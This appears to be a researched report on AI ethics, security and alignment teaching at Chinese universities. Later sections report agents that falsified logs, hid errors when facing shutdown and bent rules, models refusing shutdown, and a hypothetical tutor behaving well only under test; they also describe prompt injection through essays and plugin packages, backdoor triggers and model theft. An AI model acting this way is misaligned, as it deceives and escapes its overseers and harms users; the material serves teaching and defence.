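Beijing Normal University teaches four versions of its course, each with different ethics topics. Trainee teachers discuss the privacy of pupils' data and whether AI marks work fairly. Humanities and social science students consider AI's effects on cultural diversity and social fairness. Science and engineering students cover monopolies and biased algorithms, and art and sport students discuss copyright and originality.

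Giving each group problems from its own field is a sensible use of two hours. A trainee teacher will soon have to decide whether to trust an AI mark, and can practise on a real essay. But each group misses the problems assigned to the others. An engineer who builds a marking system also needs to know about pupils' privacy, and an art student may apply for a job through a biased hiring program.

False output and academic honesty often come up outside the ethics lecture. In introducing the Sichuan course, Zhao asks whether AI is a student's assistant or ghostwriter. In one group of 444 students, 81 (18.2%) handed in work in which AI seemed to have written more than 30% of the text. Such estimates are uncertain because detection programs sometimes label human writing as AI-generated. Still, Zhao's question affects students directly and gives lecturers an easy way to start discussing what AI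 should do for people.

Most of these topics concern how people use AI or how it affects society. Students learn to protect data, check facts and avoid cheating. They spend less time on why models make up answers or what developers reward during training.

### Where alignment could fit

The published designs come closest to covering loss of control when they distinguish weak from strong AI, as Jiangsu does in its first lesson. Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher and vice-president of Nanjing University, wants general courses to begin with this distinction, according to *2026年高校人工智能通识教育高质量发展论坛* (2026), a digest of talks at a forum for lecturers. Weak AI carries out particular tasks, while strong AI would be conscious and match or exceed human intelligence in every respect. Zhou argues that almost everyone in the field is building tools, and that today's models can be very powerful without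 being strong AI in this sense.

His distinction would help a student who believes that a chatbot loves them. But it could also leave students thinking that only a conscious machine could escape human control. TC260's latest safety framework mentions models that refused shutdown commands, and they did not have to be conscious to do so. A lecturer who recognized the mistake could correct it in a sentence or two.

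In his talk at Xiamen, Lin mentions loss of control when he contrasts two pioneers of neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton fears that larger models may slip out of control, while Yann LeCun thinks current AI is only a tool. Lin uses their disagreement to argue that students should learn how to collect data and use it with AI models, because he expects AI that learns from huge amounts of data to dominate for about ten years. He doesn't suggest that students study whether Hinton's fear is justified.

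The people who design these courses have seen alternatives that cover AI safety and alignment. Fang's survey of foreign courses includes one at the University of Exeter in Britain that covers superintelligence and existential risk and requires no background in mathematics or computing. It also describes a popular online course by the American computer scientist Andrew Ng, which has an optional seven-minute video on how RLHF teaches a model to follow instructions. These examples suggest that neither topic is too difficult for beginners, though seven minutes is too short to explore what can go wrong with RLHF.

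The lecture on large language models is a better place to teach alignment than the ethics lecture. Nanjing's lecture on these models is compulsory, and Beijing Normal University's courses for trainee teachers and humanities students cover how they work. A lecturer could show two answers to a weak essay, one full of praise and one that points out the essay's main mistake. Students vote for the answer they would rather receive, and the lecturer asks what a model would learn if developers trained it on the votes. The exercise needs no equations and takes about ten minutes.

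Many lecturers would need help to run it well. Zhejiang University made its general AI course compulsory for students who entered in 2024. In spring 2025, 67 lecturers from 29 schools taught the course, and only a few came from computer science. Mao Ruohan, a museum specialist, told Ji that he spent five or six hours preparing each 90-minute class. Lecturers like him can find good examples for humanities students, but they are less likely to add a topic that the shared slides leave out.

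Training for lecturers could fill this gap, but records of its content sometimes differ. Fang's slides list eight training sessions at Jiangnan University, the last of which is on AI ethics and includes an exercise on language models. The forum digest's account of his talk also lists eight modules, but it ends with a practical project and has no module on ethics.

### One lecture for many students

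Jiangsu's single ethics lecture is easy to dismiss as a token. It came at the end of a voluntary course, on the Friday after the New Year holiday. Students who missed it lost no marks, and the universities could still report that they had taken part. Wang Chongjun, a computer scientist at Nanjing University, said at the forum that general AI courses often put tools before thinking and technology before the humanities, use one syllabus for every major, and rely on talk instead of practice.

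The courses' enormous reach is a good reason to take even a short lecture seriously. China admits several million undergraduates a year, and most would never choose an AI ethics elective. Suppose each of the roughly 119,000 students in Beijing's city programme had two hours of ethics, as students at Beijing Normal University do. That would make

119,000 × 2 = 238,000 student-hours

An elective with 30 students and 32 hours of teaching provides 960 student-hours, so the city would need about 250 such electives to match two hours in a common course. Two hours won't make anyone an expert, but a small improvement to such a course could achieve a lot.

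A short lesson can also be enough for some purposes. A doctor who will use an AI model to read X-rays doesn't need to know how to train it, but in an hour she can learn to ask which patients it works poorly for. An hour would not prepare a computer science student to find out whether a model is deceiving its testers. Because general courses reach so many students, they are a good way to teach everyone the basics, but they don't replace alignment teaching in specialist degrees.

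The argument also depends on students attending and having a reason to listen. At Nanjing, students must attend the lecture on AI and society to pass. At Beijing Normal University, a closed-book exam counts for half the mark, so one question on ethics could make students study it. Students had the least reason to watch Jiangsu's broadcasts, which had the largest potential audience of the designs here.

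Universities could use practical classes to teach more ethics without adding lectures. Lin's course at Xiamen spends 16 of its 32 hours on them. He wonders whether colleagues will call a course without coding a "water course" (水课), student slang for an easy course with little content. The contents page of his team's lab manual lists exercises in which students use AI to clone a voice, remove a watermark from a picture and replace the text in an image, but no exercise has ethics in its title. In the voice exercise, a lecturer could ask students to write down whose voice they copied, whether that person agreed, and how a listener could tell that the recording was fake.

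## AI security in cyberspace security degrees

Most students get an hour or two on what can go wrong with AI, as part of a general AI course. Students of cyberspace security (网络空间安全) can take whole courses on it, some with laboratory work. These courses nearly always assume an attacker who wants the model to fail, which covers many real threats but leaves out failures caused by how developers trained the model.

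### A young discipline

Cyberspace security became a first-level discipline (一级学科) in June 2015, according to *Discussions on the talent cultivation of cyber security* (Weng, Ma and Gu, 2016). First-level disciplines are the broad fields in which Chinese universities award master's and doctoral degrees. Cyberspace security received the code 0839. Safety science and engineering, which deals with accidents, already had the code 0837, so the two main senses of *anquan*, security and safety, belong to different disciplines.

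The new discipline had no settled curriculum. *Suggestions on cyber security talents cultivation* (2015), which credits the discipline's approval to the State Council's Academic Degrees Committee, treats what to teach and how the field differs from existing ones as open questions. *A hierarchy model on the research fields of cyberspace security technology* (2015) describes the field as a mixture of computing, communications, control engineering and cryptography. Lecturers in this field probably found it easier to add a course on attacking neural networks than lecturers in an older department would have.

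AI security also suits security lecturers because they are used to planning for an attacker, and an AI model is one more thing to protect. AI departments have traditionally put more effort into making models accurate than into securing them, and neither of the two AI programmes at Tsinghua requires a course on AI security.

Shandong University is a good example of where these schools come from. The mathematician Pan Chengdong set up a cryptography group there in the mid-1980s, and an information security major followed in 2002. The university received one of the first doctoral programmes in the new discipline of cyberspace security in 2016 and opened a school for the subject in 2018, under the cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun. According to the university's 2024 training plan, the school is one of 16 model cybersecurity schools nationwide and has joint laboratories with Huawei, Ant and the security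 company Qi An Xin. The school's three main directions are cryptography, network and system security, and the theory of cyberspace security.

Beihang University's plan for its academic master's degree in cyberspace security has five directions: cryptography, system security, network security, application security and content security. None of them is AI security, so a student who wants to study attacks on image classifiers has to fit the project under one of the five. Beihang defines content security as technology for handling online information that affects the state and society, which covers both deepfake detection and censorship.

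AI security doesn't seem to have become a separate undergraduate major. *38 new majors added in cutting-edge fields* (Zou, 2026) names new majors for 2026 ranging from deep-earth science to agricultural robotics, but AI security is not among them. *China Adds 38 New College Majors, Including Embodied AI and Low-Altitude Economy* (Lin, 2026) reports that nine universities, including Beihang, are adding a new AI major, embodied intelligence. For now, a school-leaver who wants to study AI security has to apply for cyberspace security, a state-controlled major, or for a related degree.

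The number of places is growing, though. China's first stand-alone cybersecurity university, in Wuhan, planned to enrol its first students in autumn 2026, according to Global Times' *China's first university focused on cybersecurity to start enrollment in autumn 2026* (2026). It is separate from Wuhan University, which has its own cybersecurity school.

### Using AI for defence and defending AI

A course called "AI and security" can teach students to use AI to protect other systems, such as a bank's network, or to protect AI models themselves.

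In *专题2：人工智能安全*, a lecture in his course on internet of things security, Ji Xiaoyu of Zhejiang University covers both the use of AI for defence and the risks AI creates. His examples of defensive uses include a program that detects fraudulent phone calls with up to 90% accuracy and Google's filters, which recognise 99.9% of spam and phishing emails. To illustrate the risks, he describes a self-driving car that drives through a junction because its camera reads a slightly altered stop sign as a green light. He then discusses poisoned data, adversarial examples, stolen models, large language models and defences.

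One system often involves both jobs. The fraud detector protects phone users, but a fraudster who learns which features it relies on can change the calls until they pass, so someone also has to protect the detector. A student who has only learned to build it may overlook this, because the 90% figure comes from callers who weren't trying to beat that detector.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input, such as the altered stop sign, that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. A person would barely notice the change, but it can cause an error because the model's output depends on thousands of pixels, and the attacker can adjust all of them at once in whichever direction makes a mistake more likely.

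A model with only two inputs is enough to show how this works. It multiplies the first input by 3 and the second by −2, adds the results, and answers "stop sign" if the score is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.4), the score is

3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.7

so the model answers "stop sign". Now let an attacker change each input by at most 0.2. Four combinations use the whole allowance:

| Change to first input | Change to second input | New score | Answer |
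|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | −0.2 | 1.7 | Stop sign |
| +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.9 | Stop sign |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | Stop sign |
| −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Something else |

Only the change in the last row flips the label. It lowers the score by 0.2 × (3 + 2) = 1.0, the most any permitted change can. A tester who added random noise would usually conclude that the model was robust, even though an attacker who knew the weights would choose that change immediately.

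The danger grows with the number of inputs. If there are 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of only 0.01, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0. This is the same as before, although each change is 20 times smaller.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on the worst inputs they can find. Ordinary training chooses the model's parameters, θ, to make the average loss small, where the loss L measures how wrong an answer is. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that average:

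minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and δ is the attacker's change, of size at most ε. E is the expected value over the examples the model will be given. The inner step finds the change that increases the model's error most. The outer step adjusts θ to keep the error low even under that change.

In the small example, θ is the pair of weights and ε is 0.2. A common loss for a positive example with score s is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). Ordinary training uses the clean score of 0.7, which gives a loss of 0.40. Adversarial training uses the worst score, −0.3, which gives a loss of 0.85, so the example has a much larger effect on the weights.

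Suppose training responds by cutting the second weight to zero. The clean score rises to 1.5, and the attacker can now lower it by only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, to 0.9, so the model still recognizes the stop sign. But the second input may have been useful. A different sign, with inputs (0.5, 0.9), scored −0.3 with the old weights, and the model correctly rejected it. With the new weights it scores 1.5, and the model mistakes it for a stop sign. Training on many examples balances these two kinds of error, which is why a model that resists attacks better often makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

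No simple formula gives the worst change for a large neural network, so the training program estimates which direction raises the loss fastest, takes a small step that way, pulls the result back within ε, and repeats. With ten such steps, each model update takes roughly 11 times as much computation.

Adversarial training also protects only against the attacks its designers allowed for. If ε limits each pixel to a tiny change, the model may still fail when someone puts a bright sticker on one corner of the sign, because the sticker changes a few pixels by a lot. The ten-step search can also miss the worst change, so a defence may look strong in the developers' tests only because their attack was weak.

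### Poisoned data and backdoors

Attackers use adversarial examples against a finished model. In data poisoning, they tamper with the training data beforehand, perhaps by posting mislabelled pictures that a developer later collects. Crude poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, which testing may reveal.

A backdoor is harder to notice. Suppose a developer has 10,000 training images of road signs, and an attacker adds 100 images of stop signs, each with a small yellow square as the trigger and the label "speed limit". The model learns to read signs correctly, but also that a yellow square means "speed limit". Its accuracy on ordinary test images may not change, because none of them has the square. Students therefore need two measurements: accuracy on clean images, and the share of images with the trigger that the model mislabels as the attacker intended.

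Defenders can record where data came from, look for groups of examples that the model processes unusually, search for a small pattern that changes the labels the model gives to many inputs, or train the model further on data they trust. Each method relies on certain data or assumptions. Further training is possible only if defenders have trusted data, and a search for small patterns may miss a trigger made of an ordinary phrase or a certain kind of lighting.

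In conventional software, engineers can trace such faults to a line of code. Huawei's *AI安全白皮书*, a white paper on protecting AI models, says the root of the problem is that machine learning is complex and hard to interpret, and warns that attacks on one model often work on another. The company recommends defences against known attacks, then testing and strengthening the model itself, and then safeguards in the system around it. These safeguards are useful when the other measures fail. For example, a car that also checks its map for a junction doesn't depend entirely on reading the sign.

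### Privacy attacks and stolen models

Attackers can learn about a model's training data without breaking into a server. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Models often give higher confidence scores to examples they were trained on. If a hospital's X-ray model gives 99% confidence for one patient's image and about 80% for similar ones, the attacker may guess that the patient was treated there. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model's answers to reconstruct what the training data looked like. An attacker can also copy the model by sending it many questions and training a second model on the answers.

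The main mathematical defence against leaks about individuals is differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise during training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let M be the training procedure. M is differentially private with budget b if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ eᵇ × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With b = 0.1, eᵇ is about 1.105, so including your record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. An attacker who sees the model therefore learns very little about whether you were in the data.

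The noise makes the model less accurate, and accuracy tends to fall most for small groups because the model has few examples of them. A developer can raise b to recover the accuracy, but a large b guarantees very little privacy. Differential privacy also doesn't stop someone from copying the whole model. Companies can limit the number of questions each user may ask, but a thief can get around the limit by opening several accounts.

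### Deepfake detection

Deepfake detection belongs to the first of the two jobs, since the detector is an AI model that protects people from other AI models. It looks for traces such as odd lighting, lips that don't match the sound, or statistical patterns left by the program that made the video. Detectors do best on the kinds of fakes they were trained on. A new video generator may leave different traces, and compressing a video for a messaging app can erase the traces a detector relies on.

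Even a good detector of fake videos can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real videos. In a batch of 10,000 videos with 100 fakes, it flags 95 fakes and 198 real videos, so only 32% of the flagged videos are fake. A platform that deleted everything the detector flagged would remove about twice as many real videos as fakes.

In watermarking, a developer hides a signal in the text or pictures a model produces so that a program can recognise them later. The method can't identify output from models whose developers don't use it, and rewriting a text can weaken the signal.

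### Language models and agents

A language model reads its instructions and the user's documents as one stream of text. An attacker can therefore write a document that the model treats as instructions. For example, text in an essay could make an AI tutor reveal the class's marks. In a jailbreak, the user enters the manipulative request directly. Developers train models to refuse such requests and add filters that check inputs and outputs. But a request can be phrased in endless ways, and a filter strict enough to catch most harmful versions will also block a student's honest question about computer viruses.

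Agents pose greater risks because they can act. TC260 published a 90-page report in 2026 that sorts 11 threats to agents by four abilities: perception, planning, memory and action. If the tutor could send emails and remember past sessions, the hidden instruction in the essay would enter through perception. It could stay in memory until the next week and then cause the tutor to email the wrong person. Concordia AI observes that the report concentrates on near-term problems such as leaks and unauthorised tool use, though it also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

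The same newsletter describes two experiments that would make good class material. In one, SkillJect, researchers attacked coding agents through plugin packages, with malicious code in a helper script and harmless-looking instructions in the documentation. The attack succeeded 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for directly telling the agent to do something harmful, which the filters usually detected.

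Researchers at Tianjin University assumed that some attacks would get through and built a system called AIR, which detects an incident while the agent is running, guides the agent through containing and repairing the damage, and writes a new rule against similar failures. They report success rates above 90% for detection, repair and removal of the cause. AIR and SkillJect were tested separately, so these figures don't show whether AIR would stop SkillJect.

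### Courses at Shanghai Jiao Tong and elsewhere

The best-known Chinese teaching materials in this area are *动手学大模型* (*Dive into LLMs*), a free programming tutorial that began as lecture notes for 人工智能安全技术 (AI Security Technology, NIS3353), a course Zhang Zhuosheng taught at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in spring 2024. Three students, Yuan Tongxin, Ma Xinbei and He Zhiwei, contributed to the tutorial.

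The tutorial's early version had four finished chapters, on adapting and deploying a model, writing prompts, editing a model's stored knowledge, and watermarking text. A chapter on backdoor attacks was still marked "TBD". Only watermarking is plainly a security technique, although someone could also edit a model to plant false facts in it, so the first readers learned less about security than the course title suggests. Starting with the basics makes sense, since students can't attack or defend a model they don't know how to run.

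Security takes up more of the later version. SourcePulse's *dive-into-llms*, a profile of the project, lists jailbreaks, agent safety and developing models with domestic technology among its topics. It also records 20,343 stars for the tutorial on the code-sharing site GitHub. A star is more like a bookmark than an enrolment, but no single class at Shanghai Jiao Tong could reach so many people. The team also announced new chapters on mathematical reasoning, agents that operate a computer through its screen, and alignment. Because the tutorial extends the lecture notes, its chapters may not match what students heard each week in 2024.

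A contest on a Shanghai Jiao Tong website is closer to an exam in AI security. According to the guide to the 2026 contest, the second for university students, teams work on backdoors, poisoning, model inversion, theft of private data and copyright protection. The organisers set the tasks in finance, electricity, low-altitude flight, industry, medicine and city management, and run the contest on a practice range (靶场) so that teams don't attack real systems.

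Other universities offer anything from one lecture to a whole course. Ji's lecture at Zhejiang is part of a course on another subject. Xi'an Jiaotong University lists an undergraduate course, 人工智能安全与对抗 (AI security and adversarial methods), for spring 2026 under Lin Chenhao.

Sun Yat-sen University goes further with a separate laboratory course, 人工智能安全实验, listed in its *网络空间安全学院2025-2（春季学期）本科生课程表* (2026). The practical half of the school's system security course gets 34 class hours, with four every other week and two more in the first week. If the AI security laboratory gets similar time, students have time to train a model, poison its data, measure the damage and attempt a repair. Neither this timetable nor Lin's course page includes a marking scheme, so it is unclear whether students earn their marks by breaking models, fixing them or describing attacks in an exam.

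### What carries over to alignment

Security students learn red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Alignment researchers do the same when they try to make a model lie or ignore a shutdown command. If they can't make the model misbehave, either it is safe or they didn't try hard enough. Students who have seen a stronger attack break a defence will be slower to trust a test that finds no problems.

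The habit of thinking about the worst case is just as useful. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, its average behaviour looks excellent, but a company that runs it 100,000 times a day should expect ten dangerous actions daily.

The attacker model fails when the system's own goal is wrong. Adversarial training defends against δ, the change to the input, and assumes that the loss L is correct. Suppose developers train the AI tutor with a loss that is low when students like the answer. Adversarial training, working as designed, would then find the inputs on which the tutor is least pleasing and train it to please students on those too, so the tutor would flatter students more reliably.

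Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the phone company China Mobile have studied agents that misbehave without an attacker. A filter that looks for hostile users would not catch this misbehavior. The researchers put ten leading models in situations where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Concordia AI reports that eight of the ten did so more than 65% of the time. Some falsified logs and hid errors when they seemed likely to be shut down, and others bent the rules for the person they served. Stronger reasoning didn't lower the rate, but it replaced scheming with open rule-breaking that the agent justified to itself. Because the researchers designed these situations to provoke misconduct, the results don't show how often agents misbehave in everyday use.

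A team at Fudan University found that, in its simulated environments, weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised what they were doing as legitimate work. This makes the stronger agents adversaries to the people testing them.

A misaligned AI agent resembles what cybersecurity calls an insider threat, such as an employee with a valid password and bad intentions. The usual precautions against insiders are much like the limited permissions and human approval that TC260's latest framework sets out for agents. Security lecturers already know how to teach these precautions, which would help contain a misaligned agent. After a backdoor attack, engineers can also remove the poisoned data and restore the model from a clean copy. But if the developers' own training gave the model the wrong goal, the clean copy has that goal too, so the developers have to change what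 the training rewards.

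## Alignment courses and teaching materials

Peking University has a course with "alignment" in its title for students who want to study how training goes wrong. The research group of Yang Yaodong, one of the lecturers, has also publicly released a survey, slides and training methods. These cover alignment in far more detail than the course's official description.

### Large Language Models and Alignment

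Yang teaches "Large Language Models and Alignment" with Zhu Yixin, who also teaches in the university's psychology school. The course runs in autumn for graduate students and upper-year undergraduates, and Tsinghua University cross-lists it. Zhu Yixin's course list, *Teaching*, describes the content as the theory, algorithms and hardware of large language models, "accelerated computing, and more". The description does not mention alignment, so it is unclear how much of the course covers it.

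The entry dates from August 2024 and was still on the page after Zhu Yixin added another course in August 2026. This suggests that the course continues but doesn't prove that it has run every autumn.

The alignment course's number starts with the same four digits as that of Yang's Multi-agent Systems, a course at Yuanpei College, the university's college for interdisciplinary undergraduates. Multi-agent Systems is a restricted elective for third-year AI students. The college's spring 2026 timetable lists it with 3 credits, 51 class hours and 50 students. If the alignment course has the same format, it reaches a few dozen students a year.

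The Tong Class is also based at Yuanpei. According to Peking University's *最强联合PLUS！北大清华通用人工智能实验班开启！*, the class has had a counterpart in Tsinghua's automation department since 2021, and Zhu Songchun leads both. That partnership may explain why Tsinghua students can take the alignment course.

The Tong Class is small. Its 2023 admissions brochure offered at most 35 places, all for students already at Yuanpei. The degree takes 140 credits, including 26 for mathematics and physics, 21 for core AI courses and 12 for AI electives. The course list includes the class's ethics and governance course but nothing with alignment in the title. An earlier brochure with the same credit totals told students to choose four advanced courses, which works out at 3 credits each. A student who could count the alignment course as one of the four would spend

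3 ÷ 140 = 0.021, or 2.1%

of the degree on it, and only part of that on alignment.

This is a small share for a programme that trains people to build general AI, described in the brochures as the frontier of the next 10 to 20 years. Students who want more could study alignment in the directed research course that Zhu Yixin offers the Tong Class every semester, if a supervisor agreed to the project.

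### Four aims and a cycle

Yang's group published *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* in autumn 2023, with Ji Jiaming as first author, and the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* accepted it in 2025. It is for beginners as well as researchers, and it gives a lecturer a ready-made plan for a course. The survey sets out four aims, abbreviated as RICE, which the AI tutor can illustrate:

- **Robustness:** the tutor gives sound feedback even on an unusual essay, or one with hidden instructions.
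- **Interpretability:** people can find out how the tutor arrived at its feedback.
- **Controllability:** staff can direct, correct and stop the tutor.
- **Ethicality:** the tutor respects the moral standards of the society it works in.

A system can meet one aim and fail another. For example, a fully controllable AI tutor would mark unfairly if staff told it to. The aim of ethicality can also include political requirements.

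The survey divides the work into forward alignment, which means training a system to meet the aims, and backward alignment, which means gathering evidence about the trained system and governing its use.

Forward alignment includes learning from feedback, of which RLHF is the main example, and how systems behave in situations unlike their training. If the longer essays in the tutor's training data were usually the better ones, the tutor could learn to reward length, and nobody would notice until a student submitted a long, padded essay. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the system remains competent but pursues a goal that only happened to match the right one during training.

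Backward alignment has two parts, assurance and governance. For assurance, developers test a system for dangerous behaviour, study its internal workings, and check whether it follows human values. Governments, companies and outside bodies such as auditors carry out governance.

The two halves form a cycle. Developers write down what they want and train the tutor. Testers then discover that it rewards padding, so the developers add a requirement about length, collect new examples and train it again. The cycle depends on the tests, though. If the tutor marked well only when it detected a test, the testers would approve it and the developers would start the next round wrongly believing that it marks well.

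The distinction is also useful for judging a course. An alignment course that covers only training methods is incomplete, because students also need to learn how to find out whether the training worked.

### How RLHF works

RLHF usually starts with a model already trained to predict text and imitate good answers. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Comparing answers is easier than scoring them. Two teachers might disagree about whether an explanation deserves six or eight out of ten, but agree that it is clearer than another.

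Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a number r. It predicts people's choices with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the reward model expects people to choose A 73% of the time. Equal rewards would give 50%.

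During training, the loss is −ln of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. A larger loss makes the training program change the rewards more.

In the last stage, the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is only reliable for answers similar to the ones people compared. Without it, the language model could drift towards strange text that scores well but that nobody would want to read.

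In the case of the flattering AI tutor, if 73% of raters choose warm praise for a weak essay over accurate criticism, a reward model that scores the praise higher is working correctly, because it predicts the raters' choices well. Better mathematics or more data from the same raters wouldn't fix the flattery. The developers would have to ask a different question, such as which answer would help the student write a better second draft.

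### Safe RLHF

A single comparison can also mix judgements of helpfulness and safety. If someone asks a chatbot how to open a locked door without a key, a detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal is safer. Some raters will choose the answer and others the refusal, and the reward model is trained on their choices without any record of which quality each rater had in mind.

Yang's group published a method for separating the two, Safe RLHF, in 2023. Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* lists it among the team's main achievements, together with RICE and BeaverTails, a dataset of people's judgements on models' answers. The method has four steps:

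1. Raters label each answer as harmful or harmless.
2. They choose the more helpful answer in each pair, ignoring harm. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives r.
3. They choose the less harmful answer in each pair, ignoring helpfulness. Developers use these choices and the labels to train a cost model, which gives c.
4. The training program looks for the highest average reward that keeps the average cost at or below a limit.

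Step 1 is needed because comparisons determine only the differences between costs. Adding 10 to every cost would leave c_A − c_B unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine where harm begins. The labels train the cost model to put harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below.

With the limit at zero, the training problem is

maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ 0

where E is the average over the model's answers. The standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a price, λ, and maximise r − λc. Let answer A have a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Their scores are 2 − λ and 1 + λ, so B wins once

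1 + λ > 2 − λ, which means λ > 0.5

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | B |

The training program adjusts λ automatically, so developers don't have to guess it. The program raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below, but never to less than zero. The penalty for harmful answers therefore rises when a model gives many of them.

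Students could easily miss that the limit applies only to the average cost, so a model can meet it and still give harmful answers. Suppose the model gives answer A with probability p and B otherwise. The average reward is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, and the average cost is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The cost stays at or below zero as long as p is at most 0.5. Since the reward rises with p, the best model under this rule gives A, the harmful answer, half the time, and B's negative cost offsets A's positive cost. Developers can tighten the limit to −0.5, which caps p at 0.25, or to −1, which forces the model to always give B.

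The group tried the method on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, over three rounds of training. In human evaluations, the share of harmful answers fell from about 53% to about 2.5%, and raters also found the final model, Beaver, more helpful. This result is now mainly of historical interest because Alpaca had little safety training and therefore plenty of room to improve. The figures are weak evidence of how the method would affect models that have already had years of safety training.

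Safe RLHF is still good teaching material because students can see each value judgement separately. They can ask who decided what counts as harm and how much helpfulness the developers gave up to avoid it. But the method won't stop the tutor from flattering if raters find praise more helpful and nobody labels flattery as a harm.

Safe RLHF also gives lecturers a good reason to teach hardware in an alignment course. Ordinary RLHF commonly keeps four models in memory: the one in training, a frozen copy for comparison, the reward model, and a fourth that estimates future rewards. Safe RLHF adds the cost model and another that estimates future costs. Six models with 7 billion parameters each, at two bytes per parameter, need

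6 × 7 billion × 2 bytes = 84 billion bytes, or 84 gigabytes

before the program stores anything else it needs for training. A student with one ordinary graphics card would have to use much smaller models.

### Why safety training can wear off

In *Safe and Value Alignment Towards Large AI Models*, the abstract of a talk in Hong Kong, Yang (2024) asked whether language models can truly be aligned and whether alignment makes them safer. *Language Models Resist Alignment*, a paper by his group, addressed the first question by studying what happens to a model's alignment when it is trained further. The paper won a best paper award in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. "Resist" is a metaphor for how a model can slip back into old patterns.

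In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on example answers and saved copies along the way. They then trained early copies to imitate later ones, and later copies to imitate early ones. The loss was consistently lower when later copies imitated early ones, which the researchers took as evidence that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a new one. However, part of the gap could arise because early copies write more predictable text, which would be easier for any model to imitate.

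A second experiment doesn't have this weakness. The researchers trained copies of the same model on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, which were safe answers in one version and positive film reviews in another. They then trained every copy on the opposite kind of text. The copies with more good training started out better but declined faster once the bad training began. After a steep initial fall, the decline slowed as the models neared their state before the good training. The fall was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text.

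The researchers explain the results with a theory of data compression, because a model that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. They compare the model to two springs joined end to end. Pretraining is the stiff spring, because it uses far more text, and alignment is the weak one. When someone pulls on the pair, the weak spring stretches more. Suppose pretraining used 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and alignment used 20 million. The ratio is

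2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 100,000

so, under the theory's simplified assumptions, further training disturbs what the model learned from alignment about 100,000 times as much as what it learned from pretraining.

The experiments used small models and mostly trained them on example answers, without the full RLHF process, so they don't show that every kind of safety training is equally weak. University staff who train an AI tutor further on their own lecture notes should still repeat the safety tests afterwards, even if the notes contain nothing harmful. The problem is greatest for models that anyone can download, because the original developers can't control who retrains them or on what.

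### Slides and talks for anyone

Alongside its survey, the group launched a website with tutorials and slides from talks. Yang's introduction to alignment explains RICE and then divides the field into learning from feedback, coping with new situations, and assurance. Another of his talks covers broader subjects than the training methods for which the group is best known. It traces alignment back to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and living things, and discusses the risk that AI could cause human extinction and the need to keep people in control.

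Qiu Tianyi, another member of the group, gives a talk on values that draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. In a separate talk, group member Chen Boyuan analyses OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, and asks what its reasoning means for safety. Chen's talk needs updating because AI companies have released several generations of models since o1, but a lecturer could reuse the question.

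*Alignment Methods for Large Language Models*, a tutorial by Wang and Yang at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, offers a more technical lesson. ICML's slide deck *Alignment for LLMs*, probably from the same tutorial, starts with RLHF, then covers methods that learn directly from comparisons without a separate reward model.

The deck also covers preferences that the RLHF formula can't represent. For example, most people might prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, perhaps because each answer is strong on a different point. The reward model would then need r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A, which is impossible. One solution is to choose a mixture of answers that no single answer beats more than half the time. If the three preferences are equally strong, the mixture gives each answer a third of the time.

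The last part of the deck covers verifiers, programs that check an answer, for example by running a student's code. Using them keeps the raters' preference for flattery out of training, but only on questions whose answers a program can check. A verifier can test whether the code runs, but not whether the tutor explained the mistake kindly and honestly.

### Two other courses

*Safety of Large Language Models* (2025), a listing from Tsinghua University's mathematics school, Qiuzhen College, advertises a much shorter course of five lectures by Alexey Zaytsev, a machine-learning researcher. The Beijing Institute of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (BIMSA) ran the lectures between 16 and 25 April 2025. The listing is weak evidence that Tsinghua students study AI safety as part of their degree, because the series was short, another institute ran it, and the listing mentions no credits.

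BIMSA's *Safety of Large Language Models* (2025) has a fuller outline. The course was for graduate students and professionals who already knew machine learning. The first two lectures explain how language models work and where problems arise in training. The third is about made-up facts and the fourth is about attacks. The fifth covers alignment, including RLHF and Constitutional AI, in which a model replaces human raters and judges answers using principles written by developers.

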